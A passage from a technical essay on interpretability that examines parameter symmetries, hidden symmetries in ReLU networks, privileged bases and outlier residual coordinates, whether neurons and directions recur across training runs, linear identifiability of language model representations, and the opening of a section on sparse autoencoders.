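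Many current models also use rotary position encoding, which divides the entries of each query and key into pairs. It rotates each pair at its own speed, by an angle that depends on position. This puts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so S cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that S can then only rotate and stretch each pair separately, which leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. This makes new names possible, such as "the pair of query entries that rotates fastest". That name identifies corresponding pairs in all equivalent copies of a head, although the axes within the pair remain arbitrary.

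Sharing weights has a similar effect. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share one key matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every query matrix in the group must undergo the same change, at least for small changes around typical weights.

It is less clear whether anyone has a complete list of symmetries for whole transformers. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete characterisation for standard architectures, including those with rotary encoding, but Tran and colleagues know of none that covers all the layers of a deep model. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that if the function of a deep network determines the function of each layer, the network's only continuous symmetries are those of its layers. A transformer can violate this condition, because rotating its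 residual stream changes what the layers compute but not what the whole network computes.

### Hidden symmetries

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports that, under known conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only symmetries of tanh networks. Besides reordering and rescaling, ReLU networks can have other symmetries, which researchers call hidden symmetries.

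With one hidden layer, hidden symmetries are exceptional. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, finds that, apart from obvious redundancies such as duplicate neurons, they all come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For example, these two networks compute the same function:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

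Each neuron in one network is on exactly where its partner in the other is off. Reversing the neurons in this way changes the function by the sum of the terms inside the ReLUs. In this example, x₁ and x₂ cancel out of that sum, leaving a constant. They don't cancel in our two-neuron network, so every two-neuron ReLU network that computes f is a reordered and rescaled copy of the original, and the description "the neuron with a positive output weight" fits only the sum neuron in each of them.

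Hidden symmetries arise more easily in deeper networks. For instance,

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 3) − 4),

because both sides equal ReLU(x − 1). The inner neuron switches on at 0 in one network and at −3 in the other, and no test of the output can reveal which. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe several other mechanisms. If two neurons in neighbouring layers are never on together, for example, the weight between them can usually change slightly without any effect. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as the layers and the input get wider together.

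Grigsby and colleagues also argued that if no layer is narrower than the input, some region of weight space has no hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan's pair of networks is a counterexample to a lemma in their proof, but the conclusion does not depend on that lemma. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, have since proved that such a region exists whenever the input and all hidden layers are at least two neurons wide. They also show that a network can have hidden symmetries even when no neuron can be removed from it, so pruning a network does not guarantee that its function determines its weights.

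*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives an exact test for hidden symmetries in networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. For typical weights, the signs of the second layer's weights and biases determine whether the network has hidden symmetries. For example, if all the signs for one neuron are positive, that neuron is always on, so we can raise its bias and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the paper's bounds imply that at least 99.0% of possible weight settings have no hidden symmetries. With three neurons in the first layer and 100 in the second, at most 0.16% have none. These percentages measure volume in the space of weights, and training might tend to produce weights in unusual regions of that space.

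Gegenfurtner and colleagues also build deeper networks in which every pair of neighbouring layers passes such a test but the whole network does not. An auditor who checked two layers at a time would miss the redundancy.

When two networks compute the same function with different architectures, a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, compare ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one. Both equal 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. The second network has a neuron that is on only when x exceeds 1, but the first has no such neuron. Zhang and Bölcskei translate ReLU networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two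 networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one into the other.

### Two neurons that no description separates

The symmetries so far turn one network into another. To get a symmetry within a single network, split the sum neuron into two identical halves:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Each half has input weights (1, 1) and output weight 1. Swapping the halves leaves every weight unchanged, so the result is the same network, not just an equivalent one. We can treat the neurons as the objects of a structure whose relations record every weight and bias. Swapping the halves is then an automorphism, so any description in terms of weights and biases that fits one half also fits the other. A weight file still lists the halves in some order, but using that order amounts to adding a constant to the language.

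An auditor can still describe the two halves together, as "the neurons with positive output weights", and report that there are two of them.

If an uneven split gives one part output weight 1.5 and the other 0.5, both parts have the same activation on every input, but "the neuron with output weight 1.5" describes only one of them. An auditor who records activations without looking at the output weights cannot tell them apart.

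Rescaling can disguise a duplicate. Let one half keep input weights (1, 1) and output weight 1, and give the other input weights (3, 3) and output weight 1/3. The raw weights now distinguish them, but no description that survives rescaling does. Ramakrishnan shows that in a network with one hidden layer, a combination of reordering and rescaling can leave every weight unchanged only if the network contains such disguised duplicates, exact duplicates, or neurons whose weights are all zero. (His proposition multiplies the output weights by the same factor as the input weights, but the exchange only works if it divides them.)

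A name that worked before can also fail when neurons are added. The catalogue of symmetries in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) includes groups of neurons that cancel each other. Adding ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) to the original network leaves f unchanged but gives the network two neurons with positive output weights instead of one. A description that works in every two-neuron version of f can therefore fail in a four-neuron version.

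### The argument from symmetry

The case against naming runs as follows.

1. Descriptions respect symmetries: if a description fits one part, it also fits any part that a symmetry puts in its place.
2. Neural networks have a great many symmetries.
3. These symmetries move features.
4. Therefore no description picks out a single feature.

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook, makes a more cautious argument of this kind. We can insert any invertible matrix between two linear layers, and the notebook suggests that if something similar holds for nonlinear networks, we should not interpret individual units as representing individual features. At the very least, it argues, "unit 37" might represent Nonna Anna's face in one network while no single unit does in an equivalent one, so finding the face in one unit would be a matter of luck.

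Premise 1 is true of automorphisms, as the proof about formulas showed, but not of reparameterisations in general. "The neuron with input weights (1, 1)" fits the sum neuron in the original network and no neuron in the rescaled copy. We could make the premise true by allowing only descriptions that fit the same neurons before and after reparameterisation. But one such description, "the neuron with a positive output weight", singles out the sum neuron in both networks.

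Premise 2 has the opposite problem. It is true of reparameterisations, but a trained network usually has only the trivial automorphism. Suppose no two neurons in the same layer have identical input weights and biases. An automorphism must keep the inputs in place, because the auditor knows which input is which. It must therefore send each neuron in the first hidden layer to one with the same input weights and bias, which can only be itself. The same reasoning then applies to each later layer in turn. The network is therefore rigid, and because it is also finite, every neuron has a description that fits no other neuron.

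This argument holds even if some weights are equal. A 16-bit number format has at most 65,536 values, so a network with millions of weights must repeat some of them. But two MLP neurons in Pythia-70m are interchangeable only if they match on all 512 weights on their input from the residual stream and on all their other parameters. That could happen if they started training with identical weights, since ordinary gradient descent would then give them identical updates. Developers choose the starting weights at random partly to prevent this.

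The argument therefore uses "symmetry" in two senses. Premise 1 requires it to mean an automorphism of one network, and premise 2 requires it to mean a map from one network to another. Reordering and rescaling produce a copy in which the sum neuron's counterpart has a different position and different weights. They do not give the difference neuron the sum neuron's role, so the two neurons remain distinguishable.

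The same reply works for directions in the residual stream. A rotation changes the coordinates of every direction, so "coordinate 17" is a poor name. But "the direction from the embedding of 'dog' to the embedding of 'dogs'" describes the corresponding direction in every rotated copy, because the embeddings rotate too. A rotation is an automorphism only if it leaves every matrix that reads or writes the stream unchanged, which requires it to leave unchanged every direction that some component uses.

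The notebook's cautious version holds in part. Zhang and Bölcskei's example confirms that a neuron in one network may have no counterpart in an equivalent network with a different architecture, so the neuron's existence is not a fact about the function f. It can still be a fact about the auditor's network, where "unit 37 responds to this face and no other unit does" may be a true and unique description. Only experiments can show whether training would produce such a unit again.

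The symmetries of a ReLU layer even give some support to interpreting single neurons, because reordering and rescaling always take one neuron's axis to another's, never to a mixture of several. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that this may justify the common practice of interpreting neurons instead of arbitrary combinations of them. The notebook's author writes that this "sounds exactly backwards" but plans to reconsider in light of their findings. I think Godfrey and colleagues have the better argument for ReLU layers, since the analogy with linear layers fails there. But their argument shows only that the architecture treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions, and a neuron can still be polysemantic.

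### When naming does fail

A sound version of the argument is about the facts an auditor relies on as well as the network. If some transformation preserves all of those facts and carries one part of the network to another, then any description built from those facts that fits one part also fits the other, even if the two parts play different roles in the network. Naming therefore fails when the evidence or the criterion has more symmetries than the network.

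An auditor might study our two-neuron network by comparing its responses to different inputs. On the input (1, 1), the activation vector is (2, 0), and on (1, −1) it is (0, 2). She records only the inner products of these vectors, which are 4 for each vector with itself and 0 between the two. The table of these inner products is called a representational similarity matrix, and researchers often use it to compare networks with each other or with brains. Rotating all the activation vectors together gives the same table, so she can't tell whether each input activates one neuron or both. She therefore cannot describe the sum neuron.

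The auditor can remove most of this ambiguity, without changing the network, by using the fact that ReLU activations are never negative. The only two perpendicular vectors of length 2 with no negative entries are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so only the order of the neurons is undetermined. She can settle the order by describing the sum neuron as the one that responds to (1, 1).

A better similarity measure can also help. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes measures that ignore only the changes a ReLU layer permits, rather than ignoring all rotations.

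Theiss and colleagues show that the similarity matrix can be misleading. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, then compared them with larger networks. The matrices could be nearly uncorrelated for networks that computed exactly the same function and highly correlated for networks that computed different functions.

An extra rule can restore a unique answer. Under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights leaves only one possible similarity matrix. For the sum neuron, scaling by a makes this sum 2a² + 4/a², which is smallest when a is about 1.19. If all auditors first convert their networks to this form, "the neuron with input weights (1.19, 1.19)" becomes a usable name. The rule does not remove duplicates, though, because a single sum neuron and two suitably scaled halves have the same minimum,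 about 5.66.

An auditor who can only observe a network's outputs is in a weaker position than one who has the weights, because no reparameterisation changes what she sees. She can still name some features, however. If she knows that the network has two ReLU neurons, she can infer from f alone that exactly one has a positive output weight, and she can name that neuron by this property.

### Near-duplicates

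Exact duplicates are rare in trained networks, but two neurons can be so similar that a description that tells them apart is of little use. In the earlier example, changing the input weights of one half of the sum neuron from (1, 1) to (1.0001, 1) makes the network rigid, and "the neuron whose first input weight is slightly larger than its second" then fits only the altered half.

This description depends on the fourth decimal place. In the two common 16-bit formats, the next number after 1 is about 1.001 or 1.008, so storing the network in either format rounds 1.0001 down to 1. The halves then become exact duplicates again, and the description no longer fits either one. The difference is also hard to detect from activations, because when both halves are on, their activations differ by only 0.0001 × x₁. If each measurement can be off by 0.001, the auditor can be sure of the difference only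 when x₁ is above 20, and the network may never receive such an input.

Further training could also shift both neurons by more than the gap between them. The same description might then fit the other neuron, and an auditor who relied on it would switch to that neuron without noticing.

The near-identical plural latents 134 and 829 in Pythia-70m raise the same difficulty. In such cases, naming the pair is more practical. The description "the neurons whose two input weights are within 1% of each other" fits both halves of the sum neuron before and after rounding. Their combined contribution to the output stays close to 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) however the network divides it between them.

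## Coordinates favoured by architecture and training, and whether they recur

A direction in activation space is easiest to name when it lies along a coordinate axis, because the auditor can identify it by the axis number. That number is useful only if the network treats its axes differently from other directions, in which case the axes form a privileged basis. An auditor who expects the developer to retrain the model also needs to know whether the same axes will have the same roles after retraining.

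### Axes favoured by an activation function

ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive (1, 1) from one input and (1, 2) from another. Neither vector has negative entries, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and later layers can distinguish the inputs. This is still true if we swap the neurons before applying ReLU. But if we instead rotate the vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise, they become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and ReLU turns both into (0, 1), so no later layer can distinguish the inputs.

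The only symmetries of a ReLU layer are reorderings and positive rescalings of its neurons. Godfrey and colleagues proved that if all of these transformations map a finite set of rays from the origin to itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron axis. The neuron axes are therefore privileged whatever the layer's weights are.

Experiments on trained networks support this. Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy far more than a random reordering and rescaling did. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated and froze one layer after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. The final network was about as inaccurate as one whose frozen layers had never been trained.

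Some evidence also suggests that these axes carry meaning. Earlier researchers had found that single neurons in image classifiers match human concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that rotating the axes reduced the number of interpretable units when the output they examined had a ReLU, but not when it had no activation function.

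### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

No activation function acts on the residual stream, so researchers expected its coordinates to be arbitrary. If a feature's direction in a stream of d dimensions is random, each coordinate typically carries about 1/√d of the feature's strength, or about 1/36 when d is 1,280.

Tim Dettmers found that some residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. They counted a value as an outlier if it was above 6 or below −6. Across 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer produced outliers in 20 to 60 coordinates.

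Since any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which shows how extreme the largest values in a list are. For numbers x with mean μ, it is

average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ (average of (x − μ)²)².

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues applied the formula to the 1,280 entries of each token's activation vector and averaged the results over many tokens. They argued that the answer should be 3 if the basis is not privileged:

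- A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and then rescale the vector. If features have random directions, their coordinates therefore look like draws from a normal distribution.
- An activation vector is a weighted sum of features, and a weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal.
- The entries of the activation vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3.

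At the other extreme, a vector with one nonzero entry among 1,280 has a kurtosis of 1,278. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the strengths of features lying along the axes might happen to follow a normal distribution.

The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activation vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the model's own axes.

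### The search for a cause

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of the extreme values, because its effect depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that works the same way in every rotated basis. This model performed as well as the original, and its values were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding error was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the residual stream of the trained RMSNorm model and adjusted the weights to match. The rotation changed the model's loss (its average prediction error) of about 3.02 by much less than a change of random seed does.

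Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and the reverse rotation when it wrote, so the layers all computed in one basis while the stream carried information in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a basis.

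The model with a shared rotation and the model with independent rotations both learned about as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues looked at the vectors just after the shared rotation, in the basis where the layers computed, the extreme values were about as strong as usual. With independent rotations, only a small effect remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers seem to build up when many layers work in the same basis, and they are not necessary for good performance.

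The remaining candidate was Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights during training. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam changes both by the same amount, whereas gradient descent changes the first three times as much. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam moves the weights in line with the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and could not rule out a cause nobody had thought of.

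A later direct comparison supports the claim that Adam causes these outliers. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, developed a kurtosis more than 100 above the expected 3. When the same model was trained by gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes, its kurtosis stayed at about 3 throughout, although it needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Only the optimiser differed, so this is strong evidence for that model, but the model is very small.

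### Whether a favoured axis means anything

Two auditors who have the weights can both find "the residual coordinate with the largest values". A rotated copy of the model makes the same predictions but may have no coordinate that stands out. So the description can be true, fit only one coordinate and be easy to check without revealing anything about what the model represents. Elhage and colleagues explained why large values line up with the axes, but did not establish what those values represent.

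Some directions in the residual stream have a clear role. The unembedding matrix has one vector per token, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the final residual vector. Subtracting the vector for "is" from the vector for "are" therefore gives a direction that measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". Oskin (2026) argues in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that the unembedding supplies the privileged directions in a space that is otherwise arbitrary.

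These directions are more useful at the end of a network than in the middle. Oskin trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. For every vector a layer added to the stream, Oskin computed the token scores it would produce by itself and measured the angle between those scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 0° would mean the two lists were proportional. For attention, the angle was between 75° and 96° at every layer. For the MLP layers, it was about 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° at the end.

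The unembedding vectors of the 50,257 tokens almost certainly span all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If they do, every direction affects some token's score, and Oskin's conclusion that the middle layers work in directions the unembedding discards is too strong. An angle near 90° shows only that a vector does little to favour the model's final answer.

### Whether neurons recur

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. In each layer, they paired neurons across the two networks to make the partners' activity as similar as possible, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score stayed well below 1 and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

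This was surprising because researchers had often reordered the neurons of one wide network, averaged its weights with those of another, and got a network that still worked, which had suggested that the two networks were nearly the same apart from the order of their neurons. Brown and colleagues found that wider networks are also better at tolerating averaging without reordering, and even averaging with a network of random weights. Successful averaging is therefore partly a sign of robustness to noise, and can't establish that the neurons match.

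Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. When the join could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy usually dropped by less than about 10 percentage points, which suggests that the two networks' neurons were substantially similar. But an unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so one network's neurons were not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

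Neuron axes can matter a great deal within one network even if other axes would have worked too. If an auditor finds that neuron 37 responds to faces, that finding applies to one training run. In the next run, the same information may be spread over several neurons.

### Whether residual directions recur

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. He passed the same text through pairs of models and calculated the rotation that best mapped one model's residual vectors onto the other's. If the coordinates recurred, this rotation would come close to leaving them unchanged or simply reordering them.

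McCann measured the distance between two matrices by squaring the differences between their entries, adding them up and taking the square root. A random rotation in 512 dimensions is typically √(2 × 512) = 32 from the identity. The fitted rotations averaged 31.99, and 80% of them were between 31.94 and 32.03. If just ten dimensions had stayed the same, the expected distance would have been √(1024 − 20), or about 31.69, so the test is quite sensitive. The nearest reordering of the dimensions was only about 7% closer than the identity, as expected for a random rotation.

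McCann trained an SAE on one model and tested how well it could reconstruct the residual vectors of the others. Before the rotation, it did worse than always guessing the average vector from the third layer onwards. After the rotation, it accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation. McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in differently rotated coordinates.

That reconstruction result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a smaller model, McCann's SAE also reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the two sets of vectors have similar means and covariances.

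A stricter test is whether individual latents are active on the same tokens in both models. Their average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of latents reached a correlation above 0.5. A rotation therefore accounts for much of the difference between the models, but an auditor cannot rely on it to map a particular feature from one model to the other.

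Some directions carry over between networks that share weights. McCann trained a small transformer to process sequences of brackets, then trained four more using the original's input and output matrices, which were kept frozen so that only the inner layers could differ. A direction that shifted the original network's estimate of nesting depth worked almost equally well in the other four, because the shared output matrix gave it the same role in each. A direction for closing brackets, which depended mainly on the inner layers, reduced accuracy in the other four at a strength that had no effect on the original.

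The Pythia models share no trained weights. McCann took directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one model and added them to the others without rotating them. All three directions disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did the source model's.

Oskin found a similar split between two models trained from different seeds. After a rotation to align them, the models' unembeddings matched fairly well, with 81% of the variation in common. But the models' directions for concepts in their intermediate layers were still about 90° apart, as they would be for unrelated models.

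Directions can also move during a single training run. McCann compared layer 3 of one Pythia model after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) from one checkpoint failed on the other, but after a rotation it accounted for 73% of the variation. The fitted rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, about half the distance between separately trained models. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that a direction an auditor saves early in training may not still work at the end.

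### When neurons have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that a sufficiently hard task leaves so few efficient solutions that different networks must agree even on their individual neurons. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns the inputs to one network's activation functions into the inputs to the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if this map pairs each neuron with a single neuron in the other network, apart from a change of scale.

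Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier layer, as long as that layer's neurons are in use. A ReLU neuron is in use if some inputs turn it on, others turn it off, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

The proof relies on the bend that a ReLU creates wherever its input crosses zero. Suppose the neurons in one network receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and those in another receive x₁ and x₂. A linear map turns the second pair of inputs into the first, so the networks are weakly aligned before the ReLU. But the first network's outputs bend along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, while the second's bend along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Applying a linear map to the outputs cannot move these bends, so the networks cannot be weakly aligned at the next layer. Any two networks that are weakly aligned at both layers must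 therefore have the same bends, and each bend belongs to a particular neuron.

The guaranteed share of neurons with partners depends on the task. If every network that solves the task must use at least m of the d neurons in a layer, at least m/d of that layer's neurons must have partners. With m = 600 and d = 1,000, that is at least 60%.

A further theorem shows that in minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons, weak alignment at the final layer is enough for alignment to spread backwards one layer at a time. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour these exceptions, though they have not ruled it out.

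For transformers, they conclude that MLP neurons and attention heads have to align, while the coordinates of the residual stream remain free. The claim about the residual stream fits McCann's results. The claim about neurons and heads is harder to reconcile with Brown and colleagues, whose trained networks had poorly matched neurons. Very wide networks may have many redundant neurons, which would make m/d small and the theorem's guarantee weak, but this does not explain why most of the trained pairs matched worse than untrained ones.

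Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is moderate or high in large language models, because predictions keep improving as models grow, which suggests that larger models use their extra neurons. They propose estimating m/d by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks. Until someone does this, auditors have a theoretical reason to look for recurring neurons in language models but can't be sure of finding them.

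### What identical predictions guarantee

If two language models give every next token the same probability after every text, then, under a further condition, their final hidden vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

Let f(x) be the final vector after text x, and g(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The probability of y after x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Let f′ and g′ be the corresponding vectors in the second model. The proof is short:

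1. Both models give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens a and b. Taking logarithms gives (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x).
2. If the vectors have d entries, choose d pairs of tokens and put their differences into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every text.

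The further condition, called diversity, requires d pairs of tokens for which both matrices are invertible. This takes at least d + 1 tokens, and a model with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 has more than enough. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make the condition very unlikely to fail.

For example, let f(x) = (2, 1), let the difference between "are" and "is" be (1, 0), and let the difference between "ran" and "is" be (0, 1). The log ratios are 2 and 1. A second model with f′(x) = (3, 1) and differences (1, −1) and (0, 1) would have the same log ratios, 3 − 1 = 2 and 1. The map from (u, v) to (u + v, v) turns every final vector of the first model into the corresponding vector of the second. But the two differences are perpendicular in the first model and 135° apart in the second.

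| Property of the final vectors | Effect of an invertible linear map |
| --- | --- |
| Value of a particular coordinate | can change |
| Lengths, angles and cosine similarity | can change |
| Which two texts have the closest vectors | can change |
| Whether a linear classifier can separate two groups of texts | stays the same |
| Whether two differences between vectors are parallel | stays the same |
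| Dimension of a subspace | stays the same |

"The direction from 'is' to 'are' in the unembedding" therefore works as a name in every model with the same predictions, provided that the diversity condition holds. The claim that the number direction is perpendicular to the tense direction may be true of one such model and false of another. An auditor with the weights can measure that angle, but she should report it as a fact about the model she measured.

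*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and to models without diversity. Suppose the final vector has three entries, and every token's unembedding vector has the same third entry. The third entry of the final vector then raises or lowers every token's score equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. A model could store anything there, and another model with the same predictions could distort it in any way or omit it. The linear map therefore relates only the parts of the vectors that influence the predictions.

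Within those parts, even a geometric fact can be visible in a model's outputs. Marconato and colleagues show that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when

log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

after every text, for some fixed nonzero β. An auditor who can see only the probabilities could look for violations of this equation. Without diversity, though, the complete vectors need not be parallel in every equivalent model.

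The paper's title refers to properties that hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, in some models, adding a question such as "Is the text written in English?" to the end of a text might change the final vector by the same linear map plus a constant for every text. A linear classifier could then read the model's answer from the vector of the original text alone. If this property involves only the parts that influence predictions, every model with the same predictions must share it.

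The theorem's main assumption is that two models make identical predictions, which real models never do exactly. Marconato and colleagues point out that the predictions would match if both models learned the true distribution of text perfectly, but the models may lack the capacity to do so. Models of this kind also give every string a probability above zero, so they cannot exactly match a distribution in which some strings never occur. The theorem also requires the two models to have the same vocabulary.

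Approximate versions of the result appear in practice. Roeder and colleagues found that the final vectors of separately trained image models became closer to linear maps of each other with more data and larger networks. They also compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers matched better than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. Identical predictions do not guarantee that the earlier vectors of two models are linearly related.

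### Fixing the coordinates before training

Developers could make features easier to find again in a new network by fixing some of its layers before training the rest. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few layers into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing two blocks of layers was enough to make the neurons in the later layers match much better between the two networks.

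Oskin chose a random basis before training and penalised correlations between the model's residual coordinates in that basis. Seven of eight training runs succeeded, and the early layers of those models aligned with the chosen basis. The models did as well as ordinary ones on two language tests and were only slightly worse at predicting text. But reordering the axes doesn't change the penalty, so two models could align with the same basis and still have the plural represented on axis 17 in one and axis 300 in the other.

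In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) redesigned the network itself. In one version, they fixed some of each neuron's input weights at random values that training could not change. The fixed positions differed for every neuron, so the neurons could be told apart before training started. They proved that this rules out reorderings of the neurons when the fixed weights are zero. In practice, they used large random values, which they expect to prevent rescaling as well, though they have not proved this.

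Lim and colleagues' other version replaces ReLU with a function that multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on a fixed random mixture of all the inputs to the layer, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. They proved that this function almost certainly allows neither reordering nor rescaling.

Lim and colleagues then trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, with some weights fixed at the same values in both, and averaged each pair without first matching the neurons. The averaged network often performed almost as well as the originals, and better than the average of two ordinary networks whose neurons had been reordered to match. The new activation function helped less. Since wide networks can be averaged with little loss even when their neurons differ, this does not establish that neurons in the same position have the same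 role in both networks. An auditor would want a direct comparison of the neurons' activity, which the study did not include.

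## Sparse autoencoders: does the method return one set of features?

Neurons are often polysemantic and most residual coordinates are arbitrary, so many auditors work with the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An auditor who has Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionaries for Pythia-70m can look up their plural latents by index. If she trains her own dictionary on the same model, she needs to know whether it will contain the same latents.

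### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers z, one for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each latent has its own row of weights in W_enc and its own entry in the bias b_enc. The function σ sets most entries of z, the code for x, to zero. A latent is active on x if its entry in z is not zero.

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results:

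x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

The directions d₁, …, d_m are the atoms of the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than dimensions. Training adjusts both parts on a large sample of activations to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to keep codes sparse. A ReLU SAE penalises the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty). Its atoms all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving the coefficients and doubling the atoms. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest entries of each code and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors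 can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

This loss does not depend on what the rest of the model does with x. An auditor who treats the atoms as the model's own features assumes that the model uses the same directions that reconstruct its activations sparsely.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Take a dictionary for a plane with three atoms: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (1, 1)/√2. The vector (2, 1) then has two codes without negative coefficients:

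| Code for (2, 1) | Active atoms | Sum of coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2e₁ + e₂ | 2 | 3 |
| e₁ + √2 d | 2 | 2.41 |

Both codes reconstruct the vector perfectly with two atoms, so the TopK rule with k = 2 does not favour either. The L1 penalty is lower for the second.

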